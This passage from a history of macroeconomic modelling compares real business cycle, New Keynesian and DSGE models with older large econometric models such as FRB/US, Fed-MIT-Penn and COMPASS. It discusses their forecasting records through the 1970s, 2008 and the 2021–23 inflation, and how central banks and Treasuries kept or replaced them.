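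The newer equation is therefore easier to refute, and evidence against it appeared quite early. Hendry lists studies from 1981 to 1989 in which equations with more variables explained consumption better. In one of them, John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw found that spending followed current income more closely than the newer equation implied. They suggested that some households spend what they earn, as in the Keynesian models.

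### From household choice to a simulated business cycle

In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a real business cycle model, in which money has no role and changes in productivity cause the economy to fluctuate.

A version simple enough to solve by hand has one household and one product. Output is A × K^(1/3), where A is productivity and K is the stock of machines, which wear out within a year. If the household values next year's satisfaction at 96 percent of this year's, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, its best plan is always to save 32 percent of output (a third of 96 percent). If A is 1 percent higher for a single year, output and saving both rise by 1 percent, so there are 1 percent more machines the next year. Those machines raise output by a third of 1 percent that year, and output is still a ninth of 1 percent higher the year after, and so on. So a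 temporary improvement has lasting effects, and a random series of good and bad years produces cycles.

Kydland and Prescott's model had machines that last for many years and investment projects that take four quarters to complete. Its household chose how much to work, and worked more when higher productivity temporarily raised its pay. In the model, people work less during a recession because they choose to when pay is low.

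Kydland and Prescott next took most of the model's numbers from long-run averages and from studies of households and firms, rather than estimating them from the ups and downs they wanted to explain. Economists call this calibration. Wages, for example, make up about 64 percent of national income, which fixes the exponents on labour and capital. They then had a computer draw random changes in productivity, worked out the household's response, and compared the simulated economy with the American one. Because they had set the size of the productivity shocks to make output vary as much as it really does, only the other variables tested the model. In the simulation, investment varied much more than output and consumption less, as in the data, but hours of work varied too little.

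*Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past* (Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Adelmans had judged the Klein–Goldberger model in much the same way in 1959. That test had shown only that a model could produce realistic cycles, which many different models can do. Lawrence Summers objected in 1986 that nobody could name the technical setbacks that had supposedly caused recessions. More expensive imported oil was one of the better candidates, since a firm that pays more for fuel gets less out of the same workers and machines. But the model could not explain inflation in the 1970s or the recession that followed the Fed's tight policy after 1979.

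### Adding sticky prices and estimation

New Keynesian economists kept the planning household and rational expectations, but assumed that firms change their prices only now and then. In a version that Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983, a fixed share of firms, chosen at random, can set a new price each quarter. If the share is a quarter, a price lasts for a year on average. A firm that can change its price therefore thinks about its costs over the following year or so, and inflation depends on expected inflation:

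P(t) = 0.99 × expected P(t+1) + 0.1 × gap(t)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would reach if prices were flexible. With sticky prices, even an expected change in policy affects output. When the central bank raises its interest rate, prices adjust slowly, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and households postpone spending.

In this simple version, inflation stops immediately and without a recession if people believe that the central bank will keep the gap at zero from now on. Disinflation under Volcker, however, took time and came with a recession. Modellers therefore let some firms raise prices automatically in line with past inflation, let households form habits so that this year's spending depends on last year's, and made it costly to change investment quickly. These additions brought back much of the dependence on past values that the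 old modellers had put in directly, but each delay was now explained by the choices of households or firms.

Frank Smets and Raf Wouters combined these features in a model of the euro area in 2003 and one of the United States in 2007. They fitted the American model to seven data series, including output, inflation, wages and the interest rate, and gave it seven kinds of random shock. For each coefficient, they started with a plausible range and used the data to narrow or shift it. The American model forecast about as well as Bayesian VARs of the kind Litterman had developed, and central banks became interested in it.

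Economists call both real business cycle and New Keynesian models dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. Forecasting comparisons have mostly involved New Keynesian models.

### Sargent's equation against the large models

Economists could already test one implication of the equilibrium models in the 1970s. If only unpredictable surprises move unemployment away from its usual course, then the best forecast of unemployment should use only its own past values, and adding past money growth or government deficits should not improve it. In 1973 Sargent wrote an equation that predicted unemployment from its values in the previous three quarters. Adding past wages and prices did not improve the equation, but adding a longer list of variables that included the money supply and deficits did. Sargent distrusted this result and asked for forecasting "horse races" against the large models.

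McNees ran them in 1978 and knew of nobody who had done so before. He re-estimated Sargent's equation every quarter, using only data from earlier quarters, and compared its forecasts with published ones for mid-1970 to mid-1977. The table gives the root mean square errors of the unemployment rate forecasts, in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | Sargent's equation | Survey median | Chase | DRI | Wharton |
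|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | – | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

One quarter ahead, three past values of unemployment did as well as DRI's hundreds of equations. A year ahead, Sargent's equation was clearly worse.

The published forecasts included the forecasters' judgment, so McNees also compared Sargent's equation with an early model of Ray Fair's, which Fair had run without adjustments and without knowing future values of the exogenous variables. Over the same period, the error four quarters ahead was 1.1 points for Fair's model and 1.3 for Sargent's equation. This is the fairest of the comparisons, but the difference is too small to prove much. If anything, Sargent's equation had a slight advantage, because McNees gave it revised data that forecasters didn't have at the time.

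McNees concluded that the case for Sargent's model was unproven. The evidence is somewhat worse than that for the strict theory, which implies that nobody could beat the equation using public information. The survey forecasters beat it by half a point in forecasts made a year ahead. However, a single deep recession dominates these figures, and a linear equation with three past values represented the theory very crudely.

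### Forecasts in calm years

Inflation and output were unusually steady from the mid-1980s to 2007, and no type of model forecast much better than the others. Stock and Watson tested their three-variable VAR over 1985–2000, at horizons of up to two years. It did at least as well as equations that used only each variable's own past, and both beat a forecast of no change. But they warned that small VARs are often unstable. Larger VARs of Litterman's type had forecast well in real use.

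DSGE models joined these forecast comparisons after Smets and Wouters. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, found no single best method. For output growth, simple autoregressions were usually best at short horizons and the Smets–Wouters model at long ones, while the reverse was true for inflation. Fair, a defender of the older approach, found in *Information content of DSGE forecasts* (2019) that DSGE forecasts of real GDP contained information that past values did not, and that past values added nothing to them. He found the opposite for the GDP deflator.

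Wolters describes an earlier comparison in which DSGE forecasts contained little information about the economy's future path, but statistical forecasts and those of the Federal Reserve's staff were just as poor. When a central bank keeps inflation close to 2 percent, the remaining changes in inflation are mostly noise. Equal accuracy in such years is therefore weak evidence of which model describes the economy best.

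### The recession of 2008

The recession that began in December 2007 was a harder test, and most models failed it. Hendry thinks the DSGE models should have been abandoned when their forecasts failed then, as the large models supposedly were after the oil shocks. He attributes both failures to the same cause, which is that the models predict a return to the old average after that average has moved. Taking account of Lucas's critique does not protect the newer models from this error, because households that forecast rationally from past experience are themselves wrong for a while after an unexpected shift.

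The standard DSGE models of 2007 also had no banks and no risk that borrowers would default, so they omitted the source of the crisis, much as the models of 1970 had omitted oil. Modellers quickly corrected this. Marco Del Negro and colleagues later showed that a DSGE model with financial frictions, of a type that existed before the crisis, would have predicted a sharp contraction if given the interest rates that risky borrowers were paying in late 2008. But the contraction had already begun by then, and the researchers knew in hindsight which feature to add.

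In *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions* (2026), Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel compared eleven DSGE models and two Bayesian VARs for the United States and the euro area. Small models did well in stable periods and at short horizons, while the VARs were best at forecasting interest rates. DSGE models with features such as financial frictions did better in recessions, which suggests that adding these features was still useful. No model was best overall, and a forecaster would have to know that a recession was coming to choose the right one.

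*How Useful Are DSGE Macroeconomic Models for Forecasting?* argues that economists should not test DSGE models by their forecasts, because the models' forward-looking part depends on future events that are hard to predict, and the rest works much like a statistical model. When simple rules beat their equations, Christ and the later model-builders also replied that forecasting was the wrong test. Fair accepts that even a correct model can have large errors, for instance because stock prices are unpredictable, but he points out that it should not forecast worse than a wrong model with the same information.

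### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Forecasts published in advance are better evidence than simulations, because nobody can choose the model after seeing the result. *The New York Fed DSGE Model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) provides a record of such forecasts going back to 2011. Before the Covid pandemic, the New York Fed's model was about as accurate as the average private forecast for output growth and slightly less accurate for inflation. In the early 2010s it predicted a weaker recovery from the financial crisis than private forecasters did, and it was often right.

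From late 2020, forecast errors at least doubled for everyone except at very short horizons, and the model became less accurate than other forecasters, especially on inflation. In December 2021 it attributed the surge in prices almost entirely to temporary increases in costs, which it predicted would fade as they had in the past. In June 2022 it predicted a fall in output that did not happen. Del Negro and colleagues write of "few successes and many failures", and unlike those defenders of DSGE models who dismiss forecasting tests, they see no reason to trust the numbers from a model that forecasts badly.

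Forecasters who used other methods did no better at the start. American consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9 percent in 2021. Stevanović (2026) reports in *Who Saw It Coming?* that professional forecasters expected 3.9 percent on average over the year, even though they revised their figures as the data came in. A simple statistical equation that he estimated on all the data up to December 2020 predicted about 3.5 percent.

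Stevanović then estimated the same equation on data from 1973–80, and its forecasts came close to what happened. He also kept the original equation and added the errors it had made in 1978–79, which gave a forecast of 6.8 percent for 2021. This correction, called an add factor, worked better than any of the sophisticated methods. Most modern data come from decades of low inflation, so an equation estimated on all of them forecasts a quick return to normal inflation.

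He argues that a forecaster could have made this choice in real time, because supply chains were already under extreme pressure and commodity prices were rising. That is possible, but he picked the 1970s after seeing the outcome. Anyone who had used the same correction when oil prices surged in the 2000s would have predicted high inflation that did not occur.

The European Central Bank's December 2021 projection for inflation at the end of 2022 was 8 percentage points too low. *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic, 2025) reports a test similar to the ex post simulations of the 1970s, which put the actual prices of energy and food into one of the bank's models. Wrong assumptions about those prices accounted for about 70 percent of the error. The remaining 2.4 points would be a very large error in a normal year. Wrong inputs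 explain more of the failure here than they did in Fair's strict test on the 1970s.

Studies from 2026 still find no clearly best method. *LGB+* compares econometric models, machine learning and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and finds that the survey performs solidly both before and after the pandemic for everything except inflation. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), Christ's naive rule of 1951, which here assumes that inflation will stay at its latest rate, does surprisingly well against Bayesian VARs and machine learning.

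### Why academic economists changed

Academic economists adopted the new models for reasons other than forecasting accuracy. Lucas had praised the old models' forecasts in 1973. In 1978 he and Sargent declared those models a failure, but they called their own account of the alternative "an early progress report". No one showed a DSGE model competing with a VAR until the 2000s, when such models had been spreading through the journals for twenty years. Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler, two leading New Keynesians, wrote in 2007 that a decade earlier it would have been "unimaginable" for so tightly structured a model to capture real data well.

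Glandon and colleagues measured that spread by reading 1,894 articles from ten leading journals, published in selected years from 1980 to 2018. In 1980 none of the theoretical articles used a DSGE model, and by 2016–18 nearly half did. The share of articles that set out to confirm or refute an economic theory reached 32 percent in 1990 and fell to about 10 percent by 2016–18. Articles that built a model to reproduce selected features of the data, or used one to calculate the effect of a policy, were more common. Forecasting exercises were part of a category that made up less than a tenth of recent articles.

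These counts show what economists published but are only indirect evidence of why they published it. Textbooks and official reports support the same explanation, though. A critical blog post, *The Standard Narrative on the History of Macroeconomics* (2017), quotes a 2009 Swiss National Bank report that recommends DSGE models for their explicit micro-foundations and "coherent and compelling theoretical framework". Hendry thinks theoretical fashion repeatedly prevailed over evidence in this history. Fair (2010) writes in *Convergence in Macroeconomics* that economists rarely compare models by how well they fit. The only such comparison he knew of between a DSGE model and an old one was his own.

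Economists had a good reason, beyond fashion, to look for better foundations. Past data cannot show what would happen under a policy nobody has tried. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt argue in *On DSGE Models* that economists need a model for this, and that with equations fitted only to the past it is unclear which coefficients would change. This does not show that the foundations economists chose were right, and the consumption equation stayed in use for decades after the data had counted against it.

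The bad forecasts of the 1970s probably helped the critics gain attention. But Sims wrote in 1980 that academics still rarely used the large models as a framework for research, and that economists who did not build them were deeply sceptical of them. The large models required teams, money and constant maintenance, whereas one or two people could write and publish a VAR or a small equilibrium model. VARs are the only successors whose forecasts clearly helped them gain acceptance. According to Baksa, in *Country and Multi-Country Forecasting and Policy Models*, statistical models of this kind have often forecast better than DSGE models at short horizons, and forecasters still rely on them there.

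## Where the older models stayed in use

While DSGE models spread through the academic journals, the Federal Reserve went on using the Fed-MIT-Penn model until 1995 and then replaced it with another large macroeconometric model. The British Treasury, the Dutch planning bureau and the companies that sold forecasts also kept models of the older type. University researchers largely abandoned these models. Among forecasting institutions, the Bank of England came closest to abandoning them, but it later brought back part of the old approach.

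### The Federal Reserve repairs its model

*The Evolution of Macro Models at the Federal Reserve Board* (Brayton, Levin and colleagues, 1997) reports that the Fed's staff changed the Fed-MIT-Penn model mainly in response to events and less in response to academic criticism. After the first oil shock, they added energy as an input to production. After exchange rates began to float, they enlarged the trade sector, which had treated exports as exogenous and contained no exchange rate.

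The staff also rebuilt the housing sector. Almost a third of the equations in the first version dealt with housing and mortgages, because the law limited the interest that savings institutions could pay. When market rates rose above the limit, savers moved their money elsewhere and lenders rationed mortgages. The limits ended around 1980, and the staff replaced the detailed mortgage sector with one equation linking the mortgage rate to other interest rates. The policy change had made the old coefficients useless, as Lucas had warned, but the staff could see which equations it affected. After removing the long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the early 1970s, they left the wage-price block almost unchanged for twenty years.

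In 1975, a separate group at the Fed began building a model of several countries. It came into regular use in 1979, with more than 200 behavioural equations.

Work on a successor to Fed-MIT-Penn began in 1991, partly in reaction to the Lucas critique, as the Richmond Fed notes. Another reason was that policymakers were asking questions the staff could not answer with the old model. They wanted to know, for example, whether a credible plan to cut the budget deficit would lower long-term interest rates enough to offset the loss of government spending, and how to reduce inflation with the least loss of output. In the old model, each point of lower inflation required the same loss of output whether the Fed acted quickly or slowly, and whether or not the public believed the Fed.

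The new model, FRB/US, replaced the old one in 1996. At first it had between 40 and 50 behavioural equations, depending on how they are counted. Its builders kept the main structure of Fed-MIT-Penn, in which prices adjust slowly, spending determines output in the short run, and labour, capital and productivity determine it in the long run. They also kept Modigliani's life-cycle theory of consumption and still estimated the equations one at a time. They mainly changed how the model represented expectations and delays.

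### An adjustment equation step by step

Business investment in equipment is an example. In *The Role of Expectations in the FRB/US Macroeconomic Model*, Brayton, Mauskopf and colleagues start with the amount firms would invest if they could change their plans at no cost. This target depends on output, the cost of capital and how fast machines wear out. Firms move towards it gradually because they have to design the new equipment, pay extra for early delivery and train people to use it. The average firm closes about 15 percent of the gap each quarter.

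An older model would have represented this with a partial adjustment equation:

investment(t) = investment(t−1) + 0.15 × [target(t) − investment(t−1)]

In FRB/US, firms weigh the cost of being away from the target against the cost of changing their investment, now and in every future quarter. In the simplest case, and ignoring the small discount on future costs, their best plan is

investment(t) = investment(t−1) + 0.15 × [average target − investment(t−1)]

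The average target is a weighted average of the current target and the targets firms expect in later quarters. The current quarter has a weight of 15 percent, and each later quarter has 85 percent of the previous quarter's weight, so the next quarter has a weight of 12.75 percent.

Suppose investment and its target have both been 100, and the target then rises to 120. The table shows investment in the quarter of the rise.

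| What happens to the target | Partial adjustment equation | Equation with expected targets |
|---|---|---|
| It rises for good, without warning | 103.0 | 103.0 |
| It rises for good, and firms have known for a year | 103.0 | 108.7 |
| It rises for one quarter, and firms know this | 103.0 | 100.5 |

In the last case the average target is only 103, because 85 percent of the weight falls on quarters when the target is back at 100. Firms close 15 percent of the gap of 3. In the second case they start investing more as soon as they hear the news, so they have already closed much of the gap by the time the target moves.

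The partial adjustment equation has a single coefficient for both the cost of changing plans and the way people form expectations. If a new policy makes a rise in sales more likely to last, that coefficient shifts. The Fed answered Lucas by separating the two, so that the 0.15 can stay the same and only the expected targets change.

The estimated equations are more complicated, because firms in FRB/US also dislike changing the speed at which they adjust. Past changes therefore matter as well. For the stock of inventories, in logarithms, the estimated equation is roughly

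change(t) = 0.15 × gap(t−1) + 0.23 × change(t−1) + 0.12 × change(t−2) + 0.12 × change(t−3) + 0.53 × expected growth of the target

The staff usually decided how many past changes to include by testing which were statistically significant. The wage equation needed so many that it implied a cost to changing the rate at which pay growth accelerates, and to still higher-order changes. It is hard to think of a real expense of this kind. The equations fit the data better than those based on the usual theory of adjustment costs, but some of the theory behind them looks like a new name for the distributed lags of the 1960s.

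The price equation also has a familiar basis, a target price set as a markup over costs, with a weight of 98 percent on unit labour cost and 2 percent on energy. Past inflation has a total weight of 0.57 and expected growth of the target price 0.43. The two weights add up to one because the staff ruled out a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Energy prices also enter the equation directly, since petrol prices respond much faster than most others.

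Past inflation has so much weight in FRB/US that, unlike in the simplest New Keynesian models, lowering inflation requires a period of higher unemployment even if everyone understands and believes the Fed's plan.

### Choosing what people expect

FRB/US lets the user choose how the people in the model forecast. Under rational expectations, their forecasts are the same as the model's own. Under the other option, they use a small VAR built around inflation, the Fed's interest rate and the output gap, so they know how these have usually moved together but little else. A user can also mix the two, for instance by giving bond investors rational expectations and households the VAR.

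The choice between VAR and rational expectations makes a large difference. In *The FRB/US Model*, Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014) simulated a surprise rise of 1 percentage point in the Fed's interest rate. At its lowest point, output was 0.4 percent below its normal path under VAR expectations and 0.1 percent below under rational expectations. With VAR expectations, people in the model expected the higher rate to last longer, so long-term interest rates rose by more.

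The builders admitted that they had little evidence for preferring either assumption, because nobody knows in detail how people form expectations. That is more open than hiding the assumption inside a distributed lag, but an official who wants to know the effect of a rate rise still gets two answers, one four times as large as the other. The staff also estimated the coefficients on the assumption that people use the VAR to form expectations, so a user who switches to rational expectations has to assume that the coefficients would have been the same.

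Households in FRB/US are less far-sighted than those in most DSGE models. In the 1997 version, they discounted future income by 25 percent a year because it was so uncertain, and the next five years accounted for about three-quarters of the value of that income. Households responsible for a tenth of consumption spent their current income, which is close to what Campbell and Mankiw had proposed.

The model grew over time. *Fiscal Policy and the Inflation Target* (2014), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that it has about 500 variables and 170 estimated equations, which makes it "something of a black box to outsiders". By then the model had featured prominently in estimates of the effects of fiscal stimulus after the financial crisis. Tetlow and Ironside (2005), in *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States*, call it the Fed staff's principal model for forecasting and policy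 analysis. They had 30 archived versions from its first seven years to study.

The staff also built two DSGE models, EDO and SIGMA, and used them alongside FRB/US. The public can download FRB/US from the Federal Reserve Board's page *FRB/US in EViews* and run it. The Board updated the data there in May 2026, although the equation package dates from April 2022. The Fed clearly still maintains FRB/US, but a public download cannot show how much weight policymakers give its results.

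### British models after the oil shocks

In Britain the law helped keep the Treasury's model in use. The Industry Act of 1975 required the Treasury to publish economic forecasts and to let outsiders use the model, so opposition politicians and academics could test their own policies with it. In 2010 the government made a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, responsible for the official budget forecasts. The Office also took over the model, which it still shares with the Treasury. Its forecasters rely heavily on judgment and on separate models for particular taxes and benefits, but they use the large model to keep their figures for income, spending and borrowing consistent.

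From 1983, a research group at the University of Warwick under Kenneth Wallis collected and compared the main British models. Its public funding ended in 1999. By then few academics worked on such models, even though the government's budget depended on one.

The National Institute, whose forecasts for 1974 and 1975 had been very inaccurate, also continued modelling. In 1987 it introduced NiGEM, a model of the world economy in the tradition of Project LINK, and central banks and finance ministries still pay to use it. Like FRB/US, NiGEM can run with either forward-looking or backward-looking expectations.

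The Bank of England moved further away from the old approach. In 1999 it published a traditional medium-term model. A few years later it adopted one with a core of optimising households and firms, to which staff added equations less grounded in theory to make it fit the data. At the end of 2011 the Bank switched to COMPASS, a DSGE model that Harrison, Monti and colleagues describe in *The BoE's forecasting platform* as the centre of a larger set of models and programs.

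### Dutch planners, forecasting companies and Ray Fair

The Dutch Central Planning Bureau, whose first director was Tinbergen, added a supply side to its model in response to the high unemployment of the 1970s. In the new model, Vintaf, machines of different ages needed different amounts of labour. When real wages rose, the oldest machines were no longer worth running, so firms scrapped them and the jobs disappeared. More spending would not bring those jobs back, so the model supported the case for wage restraint. Vintaf was still a macroeconometric model, and the bureau went on to build others. Since 1986 the bureau has also calculated the effects of political parties' election programmes. Its current model for this work, Saffier, is again an estimated model.

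The American forecasting companies survived too, though mostly under other names. Wharton's company merged with Chase Econometrics in 1987 and with DRI in 2001, and the combined business now belongs to S&P Global. Larry Meyer, who had been responsible for housing on the Fed-MIT-Penn team, started a forecasting firm with its own large model in 1982 and later became a governor of the Federal Reserve. These firms' customers wanted forecasts of next year's car sales or steel output, which a DSGE model with seven variables could not supply.

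Ray Fair was the main exception among academics. He has maintained his model of the United States since the 1970s, re-estimating it and publishing new forecasts as data arrive. It has about 30 estimated equations and roughly 100 identities, and he uses two-stage least squares to deal with Haavelmo's bias. Fair also tested the rational expectations hypothesis by adding future values of the relevant variables to his equations, which should improve them if people look ahead in the way the hypothesis assumes. The additions seldom made much difference.

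### The debate of 2018

The financial crisis made some academics reconsider the old models. In 2018 the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* published a double issue on rebuilding macroeconomic theory, edited by David Vines and Samuel Wills.

Olivier Blanchard, who had tested the Lucas critique on the Volcker disinflation, argued that economists need different models for different purposes. He considered DSGE models suited to clarifying theory. He said a model used for policy advice has to match how the economy moves over time, so its builders should be free to use looser theory.

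Simon Wren-Lewis of Oxford thought that the journals had done damage by insisting on micro-founded models. The data had shown for years that British consumers spent more when credit was easy, but a researcher could hardly publish an equation that included this effect without deriving it from a household's optimal plan. He argued that academics would have paid more attention to the links between finance and spending before 2008 if they had also kept working on traditional models.

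David Hendry and John Muellbauer criticised the Bank of England for replacing its 1999 model instead of repairing it. They also thought the old model was flawed and that FRB/US shared many of its faults. Other contributors wanted better foundations that included banks, unemployment and different kinds of households. Jesper Lindé argued that DSGE models were still useful for policy analysis.

Central banks were already building the kind of model Blanchard described, which economists call semi-structural. In these models, theory determines the long-run relations and some of the behaviour, while the data largely determine how quickly the economy adjusts. The Bank of Canada published one in 2014, and the European Central Bank, the Bank of France and the Reserve Bank of Australia followed in 2019.

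### Bernanke and Blanchard on pandemic inflation

In 2023 Blanchard and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, used an even simpler model to explain the American inflation that followed the pandemic. It has four main equations, for wages, prices, and expected inflation in the short and long run. Wages depend on expected inflation, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker, and whether recent inflation was higher than people had expected. Prices depend on wages, energy and food prices, and shortages of goods. Expectations depend mostly on past inflation. The equations have lags, and Bernanke and Blanchard estimated each one separately by least squares.

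Almost all of it was familiar from the wage-price blocks of 1970s models. The main additions were the variables that forecasters had lacked in 1973 and survey data on expectations, which Klein had wanted modellers to collect.

Bernanke and Blanchard found that energy, food and shortages had caused most of the early inflation. The tight labour market contributed little at first, but its effect was growing and would be harder to remove. However, they estimated the coefficients on data from 1990 into 2023, which included the inflation they wanted to explain, so the result has the same weakness as the revised equations of the late 1970s. Because shortages had hardly varied before 2020, their estimated effect depends mainly on the pandemic. Bernanke and Blanchard also chose the variables with hindsight. They measured shortages by how often people searched for the word on Google, which nobody was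 using to forecast inflation in 2019.

Economists soon applied the model to other countries. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) uses a British version in which supply bottlenecks, energy and food prices, a tight labour market and weak productivity play large roles. British inflation reached 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts of mid-2021. In separate simulations, actual energy prices explain about half of the error at the peak, and other global factors explain most of the rest. These factors don't fully explain how long inflation then stayed high. The Bank's staff suspect that their models underestimated how much wages would rise in response to prices, a mistake forecasters also made in the 1970s.

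### The Bank of England's second thoughts

After these errors the Bank asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he reported in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that the Bank had forecast about as well as other central banks, and that its worst problem was its outdated software and poorly maintained models.

COMPASS had "significant shortcomings". It lacked a detailed financial or energy sector, assumed that people always expect inflation to return to 2 percent in the long run, and tended to bring the economy back to normal too quickly. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* also suggests that too much faith in stable expectations led the Bank to treat the inflation as temporary.

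The staff had already stopped using COMPASS to predict the effects of interest rates, which is the main thing a central bank needs a model for. They used a semi-structural model of households, companies and banks instead. COMPASS was still the official model, but perhaps its most important remaining use was to combine the results of other models with human judgment and make sure that the accounts added up.

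The judgment consisted of adjustments much like the add factors of the 1960s. Members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, thought that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models implied, so they raised the forecasts for both. Each adjustment usually carried over to the next forecast, and new ones were added to it. Bernanke accepted that judgment was necessary but warned that a constant need for corrections may mean the model is faulty. Lucas had made the same complaint about the Wharton and DRI models, but the Bank had built this model on the principles he recommended.

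Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it. He did not say what should replace it, and pointed out that some central banks use models like FRB/US while others do well with DSGE models. He wanted the new or rebuilt model to include an energy sector, inflation expectations that can drift from the target, and wages and prices that affect each other gradually.

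The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations and was considering both a new version of COMPASS and a new semi-structural model. Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues published the new version of COMPASS, which treats energy in more detail, in *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model for the UK* (June 2025). In January 2026 COMPASS was still the central framework for forecasts beyond the first two quarters, and the Bank used the semi-structural model alongside it.

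The Bank changed how it used forecasts more than it changed its main model. From November 2025 its quarterly reports included alternative paths for interest rates (Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek, 2026, *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*). The staff had also built a model in which households differ in their wealth and housing, and used it for one of the November scenarios. The April 2026 report contained only scenarios and no central forecast, as Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, pointed out in the speech *Central reservations*.

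### Convenience or usefulness

Critics can attribute the survival of the older models more to convenience than to merit. A large model takes years to replace, and the people who run it know how it behaves. FRB/US took five years to build. Its designers still estimated each equation separately because the model was too large to estimate as a whole, so the old problems of simultaneity and identification remain. The theory behind the delays is loose, and the effect of a policy can depend on an assumption about expectations that nobody has been able to check.

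Users reply that the models fit the data and cover the subjects officials ask about. *A Guide to FRB/US* (Brayton and Tinsley, 1997) reports that the model's equations fitted about as well as purely statistical ones, even though they also had to satisfy some economic theory. That is a respectable result, but the older models' main problem was never a poor fit to past data. Coverage is a better argument, because a finance ministry has to know how a particular tax change will affect borrowing, and it cannot estimate this with a model that leaves out the tax.

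Long use is weak evidence of quality. The Bank of England kept COMPASS as its official model for years after its staff had stopped trusting it on interest rates, so a DSGE model can survive through inertia just as an older model can. The Fed's decision in the 1990s is stronger evidence, because its economists knew the academic criticism, were prepared to start again, and had five years to do it. They adopted explicit expectations and modelled households and firms as planning ahead, but kept the freedom to estimate from the data how slowly the economy adjusts.
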